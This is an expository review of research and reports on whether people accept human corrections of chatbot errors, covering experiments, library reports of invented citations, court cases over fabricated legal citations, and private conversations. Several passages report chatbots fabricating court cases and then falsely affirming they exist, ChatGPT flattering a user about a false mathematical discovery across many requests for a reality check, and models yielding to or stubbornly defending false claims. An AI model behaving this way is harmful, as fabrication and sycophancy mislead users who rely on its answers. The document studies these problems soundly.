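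### Whether it matters who does the correcting

On the whole, the relevant experiments don't support the idea that people reject librarians' corrections because they come from a human and not a machine, though librarians might reasonably suspect this. In most of these experiments, researchers corrected beliefs that people hadn't got from an AI.

Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation*, studied 1,576 American parents, excluding those whose eligible children were already fully vaccinated against HPV. Some saw a Reddit-style post claiming that the vaccine raises the risk of autoimmune diseases, followed by a correction from either a bot called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user. The correction was worded the same in both cases. A control group saw neither the claim nor the correction.

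On a five-point scale where higher scores mean more accurate beliefs, the control group averaged 3.26, the bot group 3.53 and the user group 3.34. Only the bot group differed significantly from the control group. The bot and user groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that the bot was the better corrector. The user's correction may still have worked, because the control group never saw the false claim, and a correction that exactly cancelled the claim's effect would leave people level with that group. Only 46 to 60% of participants could correctly identify the source of the correction afterwards.

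In other versions, someone replied to the correction with a second objection, that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Parents' beliefs were about the same whether a bot answered the new objection, a bot repeated its first correction, a user answered or nobody did. Tang and colleagues suggest that beliefs stop changing once people see claims going back and forth. However, belief accuracy on the first claim was only slightly lower in these versions (3.42 to 3.50) than after a single bot correction (3.53).

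Two other experiments varied the label on an AI that argued with people about their beliefs, and their results differed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in other poorly supported ideas by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels. Giving the AI a more human-like style with some participants made no significant difference either. Of the people who got the expert label, 45% clearly believed they were talking to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

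Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, predicted that people would be more open to correction by a machine, partly because it is less embarrassing. They tested this with conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and found the reverse. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a human. The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, not experts. Participants saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds.

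The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their human partner was real, and their statistics imply that this was about a third of that group. If those people had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, the human label's advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the topic is their own health, and that attitudes to chatbots had worsened since the earlier experiment. Either could be true, but we can't tell which from their data.

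In other studies, too, human institutions had a small advantage or none. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, people endorsed a health correction slightly more when it came from a government health authority than when it came from a chatbot. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Sun and Pan with 754 people. Human and AI fact-checks both made participants more willing to share the correction than a simple rebuttal did, and the effect was about the same for each. Participants were also more willing to share a correction when its source differed from that of the false claim. This supports external correction, although willingness to share a correction doesn't show that people believed it.

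*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when researchers led people to see an AI as politically biased, they found its corrections less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Actual political differences between an AI and its users may matter less than this suggests. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested AI fact-checkers that matched or opposed participants' politics and found that accurate labels worked on both liberals and conservatives.

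### Conversation or fact sheet

How someone delivers a correction may matter more than who they are. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and 1,042 who believed conspiracy theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some talked to an AI that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and some discussed an unrelated topic with an AI.

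The conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat in both experiments. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points after the attack on Trump and 6.5 after Kirk's death. These differences suggest that the list alone lowered belief by only about a point more than the unrelated chat. Unlike a list, a conversation can address someone's particular reasons for believing a theory.

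The experiment about Trump is also a counterexample to the idea that a correction needs a replacement explanation. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the AI had no replacement to offer. It relied less on facts than it had in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on asking questions and urging people to wait for evidence. But facts do seem to help when they are available. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, the AI conversations studied in *Just the Facts* stopped working when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence.

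When a librarian says that a book isn't in any catalogue, the correction is more like the fact sheet than the conversation. That may be a disadvantage, although Drew's users responded about as well to a web page as to a chatbot in a study too small to settle the question. Drew had just told them the spinach claim, and few people would have had their own reasons to defend it.

### How long corrections last

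None of the experiments that corrected an AI's false claim checked whether people still accepted the correction a week later. The evidence on durability comes from experiments in which AI systems corrected other beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* describes the original experiment on AI conversations about conspiracy theories as producing a large, durable reduction in belief.

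Corrections don't seem to carry over reliably to new claims. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt on Trump's life had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second attempt, two months later, would stay hidden from most people. But when Costello and colleagues asked returning participants from the Kirk experiment about a later attack on a church in Michigan, the earlier conversation had made no detectable difference to what they believed about it. It had slightly reduced their belief in conspiracy theories in general, though the effect was barely statistically significant.

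Results are worse when researchers test whether people can judge new material without help. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real images with false captions. A chatbot that questioned people about the images immediately improved their ability to tell true from false, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, this advantage had gone, and chatbot users had declined relative to the control group. In the month-long study reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people judged news items about 21% more accurately with an AI's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

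A correction may also be less likely to last for someone whom a chatbot has misled. The participants in these studies didn't go back to the source of their false belief, but a chatbot user probably will, and may get the same wrong answer again.

### A human critic against a chatbot that stands by its answer

Searches of the research databases PubMed and arXiv turn up no experiment in which a human expert or fact-checker contradicts a chatbot and the chatbot defends its answer. In the conspiracy experiments, the misleading AI produced no further messages. ChatGPT couldn't respond to the fact-check of its article, and Drew either admitted its mistake or did not interfere.

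The omission matters because users are in a different position when the dispute is still unresolved. In most of the experiments in which an AI misled people, researchers all but told them which side was right, through a notice, a verdict from fact-checkers or the correct answer. In the worked example above, a user who heard only a critic's contradiction still gave the chatbot's claim a 70% chance of being true. If someone accepts a correction from the people running a study, that is therefore weak evidence that they would accept one from a librarian whose word they have to weigh against a chatbot's.

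In a simple experiment, a chatbot could give people a false but harmless answer to a question they had chosen, such as the title of an invented novel. A librarian would then tell them that the book doesn't exist, and they could return to the chatbot, which would admit the error to some participants and tell others that the book exists. A third group would get no correction, to show how much belief fades by itself. The experiment would also need cases in which the chatbot was right and the librarian wrong, because otherwise someone who believed every correction would appear to judge perfectly. The researchers would question everyone again a month later and record whom they had consulted in the meantime, to see whether they still believed the correction after talking to the chatbot again.

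## Experiments in which another adviser disagrees with the AI

In some experiments, participants get conflicting advice from two sources and nobody tells them which is right. This resembles a library patron's situation more than a declared correction does, although the advisers mostly state their views once and don't argue. When advisers disagree, people tend to rely less on whichever one the researchers asked about, whether or not that adviser is right.

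### A doctor contradicted by an AI

In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 135 American adults who had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered to get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. CareBot agreed with the recommendation for some participants and disagreed for others.

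When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty, which was associated with lower trust in the doctor. It was sensible for participants to feel less certain, but nothing in the session showed that CareBot was right, so they had no reason to blame the doctor in particular. CareBot may have lost trust too, but the study focused on trust in the doctor.

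Accounts of the study conflict on whether agreeing or disagreeing with the AI made the doctor seem lazy. Tutella (2026) attributed the effect to disagreement in Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, but the journal abstract and the team's earlier conference paper, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust* (2025), attribute it to agreement. The researchers' own abstracts are more likely to be correct. A doctor who consults a machine and then repeats its answer may seem to be letting it do the work. Using AI at all may also count against a doctor, since Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a large negative effect of AI assistance.

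According to Tutella, CareBot's opinion affected only the participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, who made up more than half of the sample. Disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, as the machine heuristic predicts. These subgroup findings are tentative. Even if the researchers had compared two equal halves of the whole sample, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger.

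An AI's overall agreement with an adviser may matter less than its opinion on a particular case. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read an online profile saying that a doctor's diagnoses agreed 90% of the time with those of either AI systems or human experts. Overall, neither version significantly changed how credible the doctor seemed or whether people intended to visit, though the effect depended on participants' beliefs about machines.

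### When the radiologist advises less than the AI

A larger experiment shows that an AI's disagreement doesn't always reduce people's support for a doctor's recommendation. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening had found a small nodule. Participants were divided into four groups. All four received a radiologist's judgment of the risk, and three also received an AI's. The radiologist and the AI each recommended either another scan in six months or further imaging immediately. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose one of the two options. The last column is calculated from the researchers' figures.

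| Advice | Agreement with radiologist | Followed radiologist | Chose immediate imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Both: wait | 4.55 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: imaging now | 4.01 | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Radiologist: imaging now; AI: wait | 4.63 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Participants had a lower opinion of the radiologist only when the radiologist recommended less than the AI did. They were also less likely to recommend that radiologist to family and friends (6.47 out of 10, compared with at least 7.24 in the other groups). They may have considered an unnecessary scan a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. More than a third wanted immediate imaging even when nobody had recommended it.

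The last two rows of the table show the same disagreement with the advisers' opinions swapped. When only the radiologist wanted immediate imaging, 64.5% of participants chose it, compared with 52.1% when only the AI did. The radiologist therefore had more influence, even though disagreement could damage the radiologist's standing and never significantly improved it.

People also favoured advice that matched what they generally want from medicine. On the six-point scale, those who usually prefer to do everything possible agreed 0.82 points more than others with the radiologist who wanted immediate imaging, and 0.47 points less with the one who wanted to wait while the AI advised acting. However, Madanay and colleagues used an imaginary scan, and people might respond differently to their own.

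In a study of actual patients, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that created Dr. Alex, found that access to a chatbot made patients less satisfied with their physicians and less likely to comply with them. The chatbot routinely warned against medication, particularly antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but readily recommended diagnostic tests. Patients with access to it received fewer prescriptions and more tests, so some physicians seem to have changed their decisions too. The study doesn't show that the chatbot was right whenever a patient sided with it, though avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic could be an improvement.

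### How much weight each adviser gets

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much advice changes people's answers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured this with the City Manager Game, which 69 people played as part of a university course assignment. In each round, players forecast a figure such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw advice and gave a final forecast. The advice supposedly came from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

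With one adviser, the weight of the advice is the distance the player moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (advice − initial forecast)

If a player first says 400, the adviser says 500 and the player then says 460, the weight is 60/100, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means copying it.

In the model for two advisers, the final forecast is a weighted average of the player's initial forecast and both pieces of advice, with weights that add up to 1. All three weights can't be worked out from one round. Suppose the player starts at 400, the city's AI says 500, the personal AI says 300 and the player ends at 409. The player might have given the city's AI a weight of 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28, or almost ignored both (0.09 and 0). The researchers therefore pooled 138 rounds and found the weights that best fitted all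 the final forecasts.

| Advice shown | Player's initial forecast | City's AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's AI only | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Personal AI only | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Human expert only | 0.45 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Both AIs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |

The players gave the two AIs a combined weight of 0.65, the same as they gave the city's AI when it was the only one. The second AI thus seems to have reduced the first's influence without changing how much the players relied on themselves. The comparison is rough because the forecasting tasks differed between rounds. The pooled weights also don't show whether individual players compromised. A weight of 0.37 could mean that everyone moved partway towards the city's AI, or that a little over a third of players copied it and the rest ignored it.

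The human expert never appeared alongside an AI, so the game doesn't show whom people follow when the two conflict. It also doesn't establish a ranking of single advisers, because the estimates are imprecise (for the city's AI, anything from 0.42 to 0.79 is plausible) and another way of averaging put the human expert slightly ahead, at 0.44, with the personal AI at 0.41 and the city's AI at 0.38.

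If people average conflicting advice, an adviser has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the right figure is 500 and the city expects a player's personal AI to forecast 400. If the city's AI forecasts 600, a player who averages the two forecasts will arrive at 500. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this tactic without telling the players. The players' final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 with exaggerated advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The tactic couldn't work fully because players also gave weight to their own initial forecasts.

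Exaggeration also misleads anyone who hears only one side. In some rounds, players had to type a code within seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw the advice 51% of the time with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 players never saw it in these rounds. If a doctor overstated a case to offset what a chatbot had probably said, patients who had never asked a chatbot would hear only the overstatement.

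### The cost of a wrong second opinion

A second opinion can help someone avoid an AI's mistake or lead them to abandon a right answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) measured both effects. Participants read 20 film reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative. An AI gave its judgment on every review and got 15 right. Most of the 428 people in the first experiment also saw the judgment of another person, who had assessed the reviews without the AI's help.

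When these peers usually agreed with the AI, participants followed its wrong answers 12.0 percentage points less often than people who saw no second opinion, but they also rejected its right answers 6.1 points more often. Both effects were larger when the peers usually disagreed with the AI. None of the second opinions significantly changed overall accuracy in this experiment.

Because 12.0 is about twice 6.1, second opinions look beneficial until one considers how often the AI is right. At 75% accuracy, people would gain 12.0 points on a quarter of the reviews and lose 6.1 on the rest, for a net loss of about 1.6 points. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

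| How often the AI is right | Change in the user's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +2.9 points |
| 66% | about 0 |
| 75% | −1.6 points |
| 95% | −5.2 points |

This assumes that people would react the same way to a better or worse AI, which may not be true. It also depends on the quality of the second opinions, which was poor in this experiment. The reported rates of agreement imply that even the peers who most often agreed with the AI were right only 72% of the time, slightly less than the AI. When they contradicted it, they were right 43% of the time. The peers who agreed with it least were right only 26% of the time when they contradicted it, so participants had little to gain from listening to those peers.

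A librarian who has searched a catalogue should do much better than that. The researchers estimate that when one of the better peers disagreed with the AI, a typical participant's chance of following the AI fell from about 87% to 67% if the AI was right, and from about 79% to 55% if it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a critic who was right 95% of the time, their accuracy with this AI, which was right 75% of the time, would rise by roughly 2 percentage points. The gain is small partly because people also became slightly less likely to follow the AI when the second opinion agreed with it.

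More worryingly, a peer's disagreement pulled participants away from right answers nearly as much as from wrong ones, even though they could read the review and decide for themselves who was right. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a rough sign of the AI's general quality instead of examining the particular case.

Their second experiment, with 516 people, attributed the same second opinions either to a peer or to another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four versions, people who got second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who got none, and in the other two they were no more accurate.

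The third experiment had 336 participants, and those in the second-opinion groups saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Just over a third asked at least once. Among the 31 who asked when the peers usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. This result is promising, but it comes from a small group that chose to ask. Across everyone in the experiment, having the option increased underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance.

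Lu and colleagues propose giving reasons with a second opinion so that people can work out which adviser is right, but later work casts some doubt on this remedy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI to assess skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. Reasons may therefore help most when people already know enough to judge them, and users who need a correction often don't.

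*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which internal medicine faculty followed recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had made them. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to make people favour human advisers automatically.

An AI's answer can also conflict with what the user already knows. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them. People who follow such advice may still find the conflict uncomfortable. In *Partner or Rival?*, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026) report an experiment with 432 employees in which greater conflict between an AI's recommendation and human judgment increased cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that clash.

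### Which adviser loses

The experiments differ in who contradicts whom and in what participants could find out.

| Experiment | Conflict | Could participants check? | Did they see past accuracy? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Dr. Alex) | AI against "doctor" | No | No | Trust in the doctor |
| Madanay and colleagues | AI against radiologist | No | No | Agreement with the radiologist |
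| Liu and Sinchaisri | AI against AI | Partly, from facts about the task | Yes, after each round | Weight on each adviser |
| Lu and colleagues | Peer or second AI against AI | Yes, by reading the review | No | Whether people followed the AI |

The measures in the last column may explain much of why the AI seems to fare worse in some experiments and the other adviser in others. Lu and colleagues measured whether people abandoned the AI and found that they did. The Dr. Alex experiment measured trust in the doctor, which fell. The earlier worked example showed that an unresolved disagreement should lower trust in both advisers, so the two experiments could have measured different parts of the same reaction. The radiologist experiment compares the advisers more directly, and the human adviser had more influence in it.

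The order in which the advisers speak could also matter. Dr. Alex made a recommendation before CareBot commented on it, and in the film experiments the AI was the main adviser and the peer offered a second opinion. In both cases, the researchers measured the effect on the challenged adviser. If the challenged adviser generally loses more standing, a librarian who contradicts a chatbot should damage the chatbot's standing more than their own. None of these experiments reversed the order to test this.

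Knowing the advisers' records should help people choose between them, as feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave. Players of the City Manager Game received that information, but they saw each combination of advisers in only two rounds of the part that measured these weights, so they had little chance to learn which advisers to trust.

The clearest evidence that disagreeing with an AI can hurt the human adviser comes from the radiologist who recommended waiting when the AI recommended acting. Participants seemed to prefer the advice that felt safer, and those who usually want more treatment preferred it most strongly. A librarian who says that a novel doesn't exist may be in a similar position, because the patron wants the book, the chatbot's answer indicated that it exists, and another search seems to take little effort.

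## Reports from libraries, courts and private conversations

Many stories about people who refuse to believe a librarian go back to the same few reports, which are weaker than the headlines suggest. The Library of Virginia, where Sarah Falls works, estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of those questions cite books or archival documents that don't exist. Vergano reported the estimate. Gizmodo then repeated it and added that, according to Falls, people don't seem to believe librarians who explain that a record doesn't exist. In Vergano's article, Falls talks about the time her staff waste and the difficulty of proving that a unique record doesn't exist, but she doesn't say that people disbelieve librarians.

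Gizmodo's headline, about librarians accused of hiding secret books, has even less support. The closest thing to an accusation in the article is a passage from ICRC's *Important notice* assuring readers that a missing reference doesn't mean the Red Cross is withholding information. In the notice, which Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025, the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers about references invented by chatbots. The notice doesn't mention any complaint, so the archivists may have been responding to an accusation or only anticipating one.

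404 Media has better evidence that some patrons resist correction. Alison Macrina directs the Library Freedom Project, a group that trains library workers in privacy and technology. She told the reporter that librarians had described patrons getting defensive about the accuracy of chatbots' recommendations. She was describing early results from a survey that was still open when the article appeared, and readers got a third-hand account of the patrons' behaviour.

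*Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) presented preliminary findings from the survey, which 555 library workers answered over three weeks in September and October 2025. When asked how AI was affecting patrons, respondents mentioned "unquestioning belief in AI summaries" and said that patrons were less likely to ask librarians for help. Wilson did not report how many respondents had seen a patron reject a correction. The sample was also far from neutral. The invitation, which Guild reposted in *LFP* (2025), said that the survey reflected the group's sceptical approach and focused mostly on AI's potential harms, so librarians whose patrons used chatbots without trouble had little reason to take part.

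Survey respondents said that patrons were more likely to disregard the library's own chat service because they took it for AI. Someone who dismisses a correction in a chat window may not realize that a librarian typed it, so the dismissal doesn't necessarily show a preference for a machine over a human.

The same reports include people who took the news well. Gizmodo quotes someone who went to a bookshop for an old French book on metaphor that ChatGPT had mentioned, and learned that it didn't exist. It also quotes a local history site whose correspondents start with a chatbot and then wonder why they can't find anything to support its answer. They sound puzzled rather than defiant. In *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (Roth, 2026), Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University Libraries says that some patrons now arrive with an answer they want to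 verify.

### Why a failed search settles so little

Marcyk told Roth that a librarian can't definitively prove that a reference doesn't exist, but can explain where a real article would normally appear and report that it isn't there. Eddie Kristan, the reference librarian who spoke to 404 Media, works similarly. He searches his library's catalogue and then WorldCat, which combines the holdings of libraries around the world. If a supposedly ordinary book is in neither, he begins to suspect AI, though he knows that WorldCat can miss a zine or a broadcast.

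How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on two things: how often such a search finds items that do exist, and how likely the item was to exist in the first place. If *p* is the initial chance that the item exists and *s* is the share of real items that the search would find, then the chance that it exists after the search finds nothing is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Marcyk could once be fairly certain that any citation a patron brought in existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. A patron may still assume this. Suppose the patron thinks the item is 99% likely to exist, while the librarian, who knows the citation came from a chatbot, thinks it is 50% likely. Both see the same search fail. These percentages and the search rates in this table are invented.

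| Item | Real items the search would find | Patron's belief afterwards | Librarian's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novel | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Journal article | 90% | 91% | 9% |
| Letter in an archive | 50% | 98% | 33% |

The patron ends up nearly sure that the journal article exists and the librarian nearly sure that it doesn't, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree because they have different beliefs about how often chatbots invent articles. Repeating the search will do little to change this patron's mind, but if the librarian persuades the patron that chatbots often invent articles, the patron's confidence that this one exists could fall from 91% to 9%.

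The formula relies on searches never finding imaginary items, which is no longer a safe assumption. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, passes on a tip from medical librarians to search for the exact title in Google Scholar, but warns that invented citations appear there too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. A patron who keeps looking may therefore find a real paper that cites the imaginary one and conclude that the librarian missed it.

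Ojala had expected requests for nonexistent articles to decline as more people learned about the problem, but the requests have kept coming. Many of the people making them may be new to the problem, since correcting one patron doesn't inform the next.

### Lawyers who stood by invented cases

It is much easier to show that a court case doesn't exist than to show that a source requested from a library doesn't. Published American decisions have a volume and page number, and courts give every case a docket number, so anyone with access can check what those numbers refer to. Disputes over invented cases are therefore a useful comparison with libraries, because the difficulty of proving a negative is a poor excuse for people who keep insisting in court that a case is real.

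The best-documented example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline after a serving cart hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had never used ChatGPT before and took it for a kind of "super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported his argument, and it made some up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the resulting submission on 1 March 2023. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), describes how the two lawyers responded as challenges to the cases mounted. The entry for 26 April comes from *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison).

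| Date in 2023 | Challenge | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | The airline's lawyers say they can't find most of the cases | The lawyers neither withdraw the filing nor explain it |
| 11 and 12 April | The judge orders copies of the decisions | On 25 April, they submit excerpts that ChatGPT had written |
| 26 April | The airline's lawyers report that the docket numbers lead to different cases | Still no withdrawal |
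| 4 May | The judge orders LoDuca to show why he shouldn't face sanctions | On 25 May, Schwartz admits that the cases came from ChatGPT |

Schwartz had also searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it. He testified that he assumed ChatGPT had found it somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." A library patron might think the same way about a missing book, with more justification, because *Varghese* was cited to a standard published series, at a page that belongs to another case. The decision was attributed to an appeals court whose clerk confirmed that it wasn't authentic.

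Castel didn't accept that Schwartz had been sincere throughout. By late April, Schwartz knew that he, the court and the airline's lawyers had all failed to find cases that should have been easy to find. Castel concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided learning the truth, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Schwartz's testimony that he trusted ChatGPT is limited evidence of what he believed, because it was also partly a defence. Unlike a library patron looking for a novel, a lawyer caught citing fake cases has a motive to say he was fooled, since lying would be worse.

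In a more recent case, *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a lawyer accepted a correction but kept making similar errors. Failla's *Opinion and Order* recounts that Steven Feldman filed a brief in June 2025 citing at least 13 nonexistent cases. Two days later, another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman expressed regret and promised to replace the citations, but also asked the other lawyer to check his next draft. When the judge demanded an explanation, his reply included a quotation that wasn't in the case he cited. In August, he filed another brief with an invented citation.

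This time he argued that the mistake was a clerical error and named the case he had meant to cite, but he also insisted that the citation in his brief "does exist". As proof, he attached a screenshot of a Google Scholar search that included a case with a similar name but a different volume, page, year and area of law. The participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who searched the web for a chatbot's answer may have made a similar mistake if they stopped at the first page that seemed to agree with it.

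According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), Judge Failla ended the case in February 2026 by entering judgment against Feldman's client. She found that only a few of the answers he gave her in person were true, so his account of what he believed deserves even less weight than Schwartz's. His behaviour is more informative. He gave up the first set of citations within a day of the email but kept filing new ones without checking them. In the experiments, too, correcting one claim often did little to improve people's judgment of the next.

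NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the same pattern in a New York foreclosure appeal. When the other side pointed out six nonexistent cases, the party that had cited them blamed citation or formatting errors and cited more. Its reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but included more fictitious cases, and the total reached 23.

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 225 federal cases like these in the first quarter of 2026. We can't infer from this count what share of lawyers refuse a correction, because a lawyer who withdraws a bad citation the day an opponent points it out may never attract a judge's attention. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if Schwartz and LoDuca had admitted what they had done soon after the first challenge.

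### Letting the chatbot judge the correction

During the dispute, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they too were in "reputable legal databases", according to ABA Journal. His firm subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis, which made this harder to check, but he knew of free sites where he could have entered the citations.

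It's unclear whether ChatGPT's answer led Schwartz to dismiss a correction, although people often tell the story that way. In May, he presented the exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, which implied that he had asked before the fake opinions went to the court. In June, he said he had asked only after the 4 May order, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT would say anything. Castel counted the conflicting accounts against Schwartz.

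Schwartz's dealings with ChatGPT in April are a clearer example. FindLaw notes that when the court demanded the full opinions, he asked ChatGPT for them and it fabricated those too. He submitted this output to the court, which was checking whether the cases existed outside ChatGPT.

A chatbot's confirmation of a claim is evidence only if the chatbot would have answered differently had the claim been false. Suppose a chatbot, when asked whether a case is real, says "yes" for 98% of real cases and 90% of the ones it invented. Someone who thinks a case is equally likely to be real or invented should then raise the probability that it is real from 50% to only about 52%. Schwartz's June account shows how the same "yes" can count against the chatbot, because someone who already believes the court will take it as another false answer.

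In an article on Stuff, a researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology describes testing five leading chatbots on 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model generated true and false statements about these works and tried to verify them in a separate conversation. The researchers then presented each model with its own false statements as though they were true, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that isn't in the film. Models sometimes accepted statements that they had previously identified as false. Claude resisted best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researcher also reports the opposite problem, in which a model keeps defending a false answer after a user challenges it with facts.

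People who take a librarian's correction back to the chatbot probably won't ask a neutral question. Writing that the librarian couldn't find the book but must have missed it nudges the model to agree, much as the researchers did, while writing that the librarian says the book is fake nudges it the other way. If the wording has much effect on the reply, patrons will tend to get back their own opinion of the librarian, stated more confidently.

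### Private conversations

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked a chatbot to check its own answers far more often than Schwartz did. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that ChatGPT had convinced him, over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, that he had made a major mathematical discovery. He had doubts and asked it for some kind of reality check more than 50 times, but it kept reassuring him. He reportedly stopped believing it when he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him there was almost no chance that it was true.

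Brooks kept asking for a correction, but from the chatbot least able to give one. Gemini may have succeeded because it had taken no part in the previous three weeks and so had no long history of agreement to continue. However, he had also written to experts and heard little back, which could have prepared him for bad news. Users can't count on a second chatbot to disagree. Gemini was one of the less resistant models in the film test, and it might also agree with a user who presents a theory as established.

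Brooks's case is known in detail because he stopped believing and shared his transcripts with reporters. Someone who still believed in the discovery would have had less reason to share them as a warning, so published stories like his probably over-represent people who eventually accepted a correction. Librarians' stories are biased the other way, toward people who did not accept one.

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid this problem by examining conversations in bulk. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, with two outside colleagues, used an automated method to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by validating a belief that other people were persecuting the user. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though more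 often when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate such conversations more favourably than others.

That rate is low, but with a very large number of users it could still represent many people. It doesn't measure how often users reject corrections. A transcript includes a doctor's or a friend's objection only if the user mentioned it. Someone who closes the chat and takes the friend's advice looks the same in the data as someone who never heard an objection.

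### Corrections that leave no trace

Librarians' accounts also leave out how many patrons accept a correction. If two libraries each told 500 patrons a year that a title was invented, and 10 patrons argued at one library and 200 at the other, librarians at both could truthfully tell a reporter that patrons refuse to believe them. Even the first library would have an argument nearly every month. Reports like Macrina's are therefore good evidence that refusals happen, and perhaps that they have become more common, but they are compatible with almost any rate of refusal.

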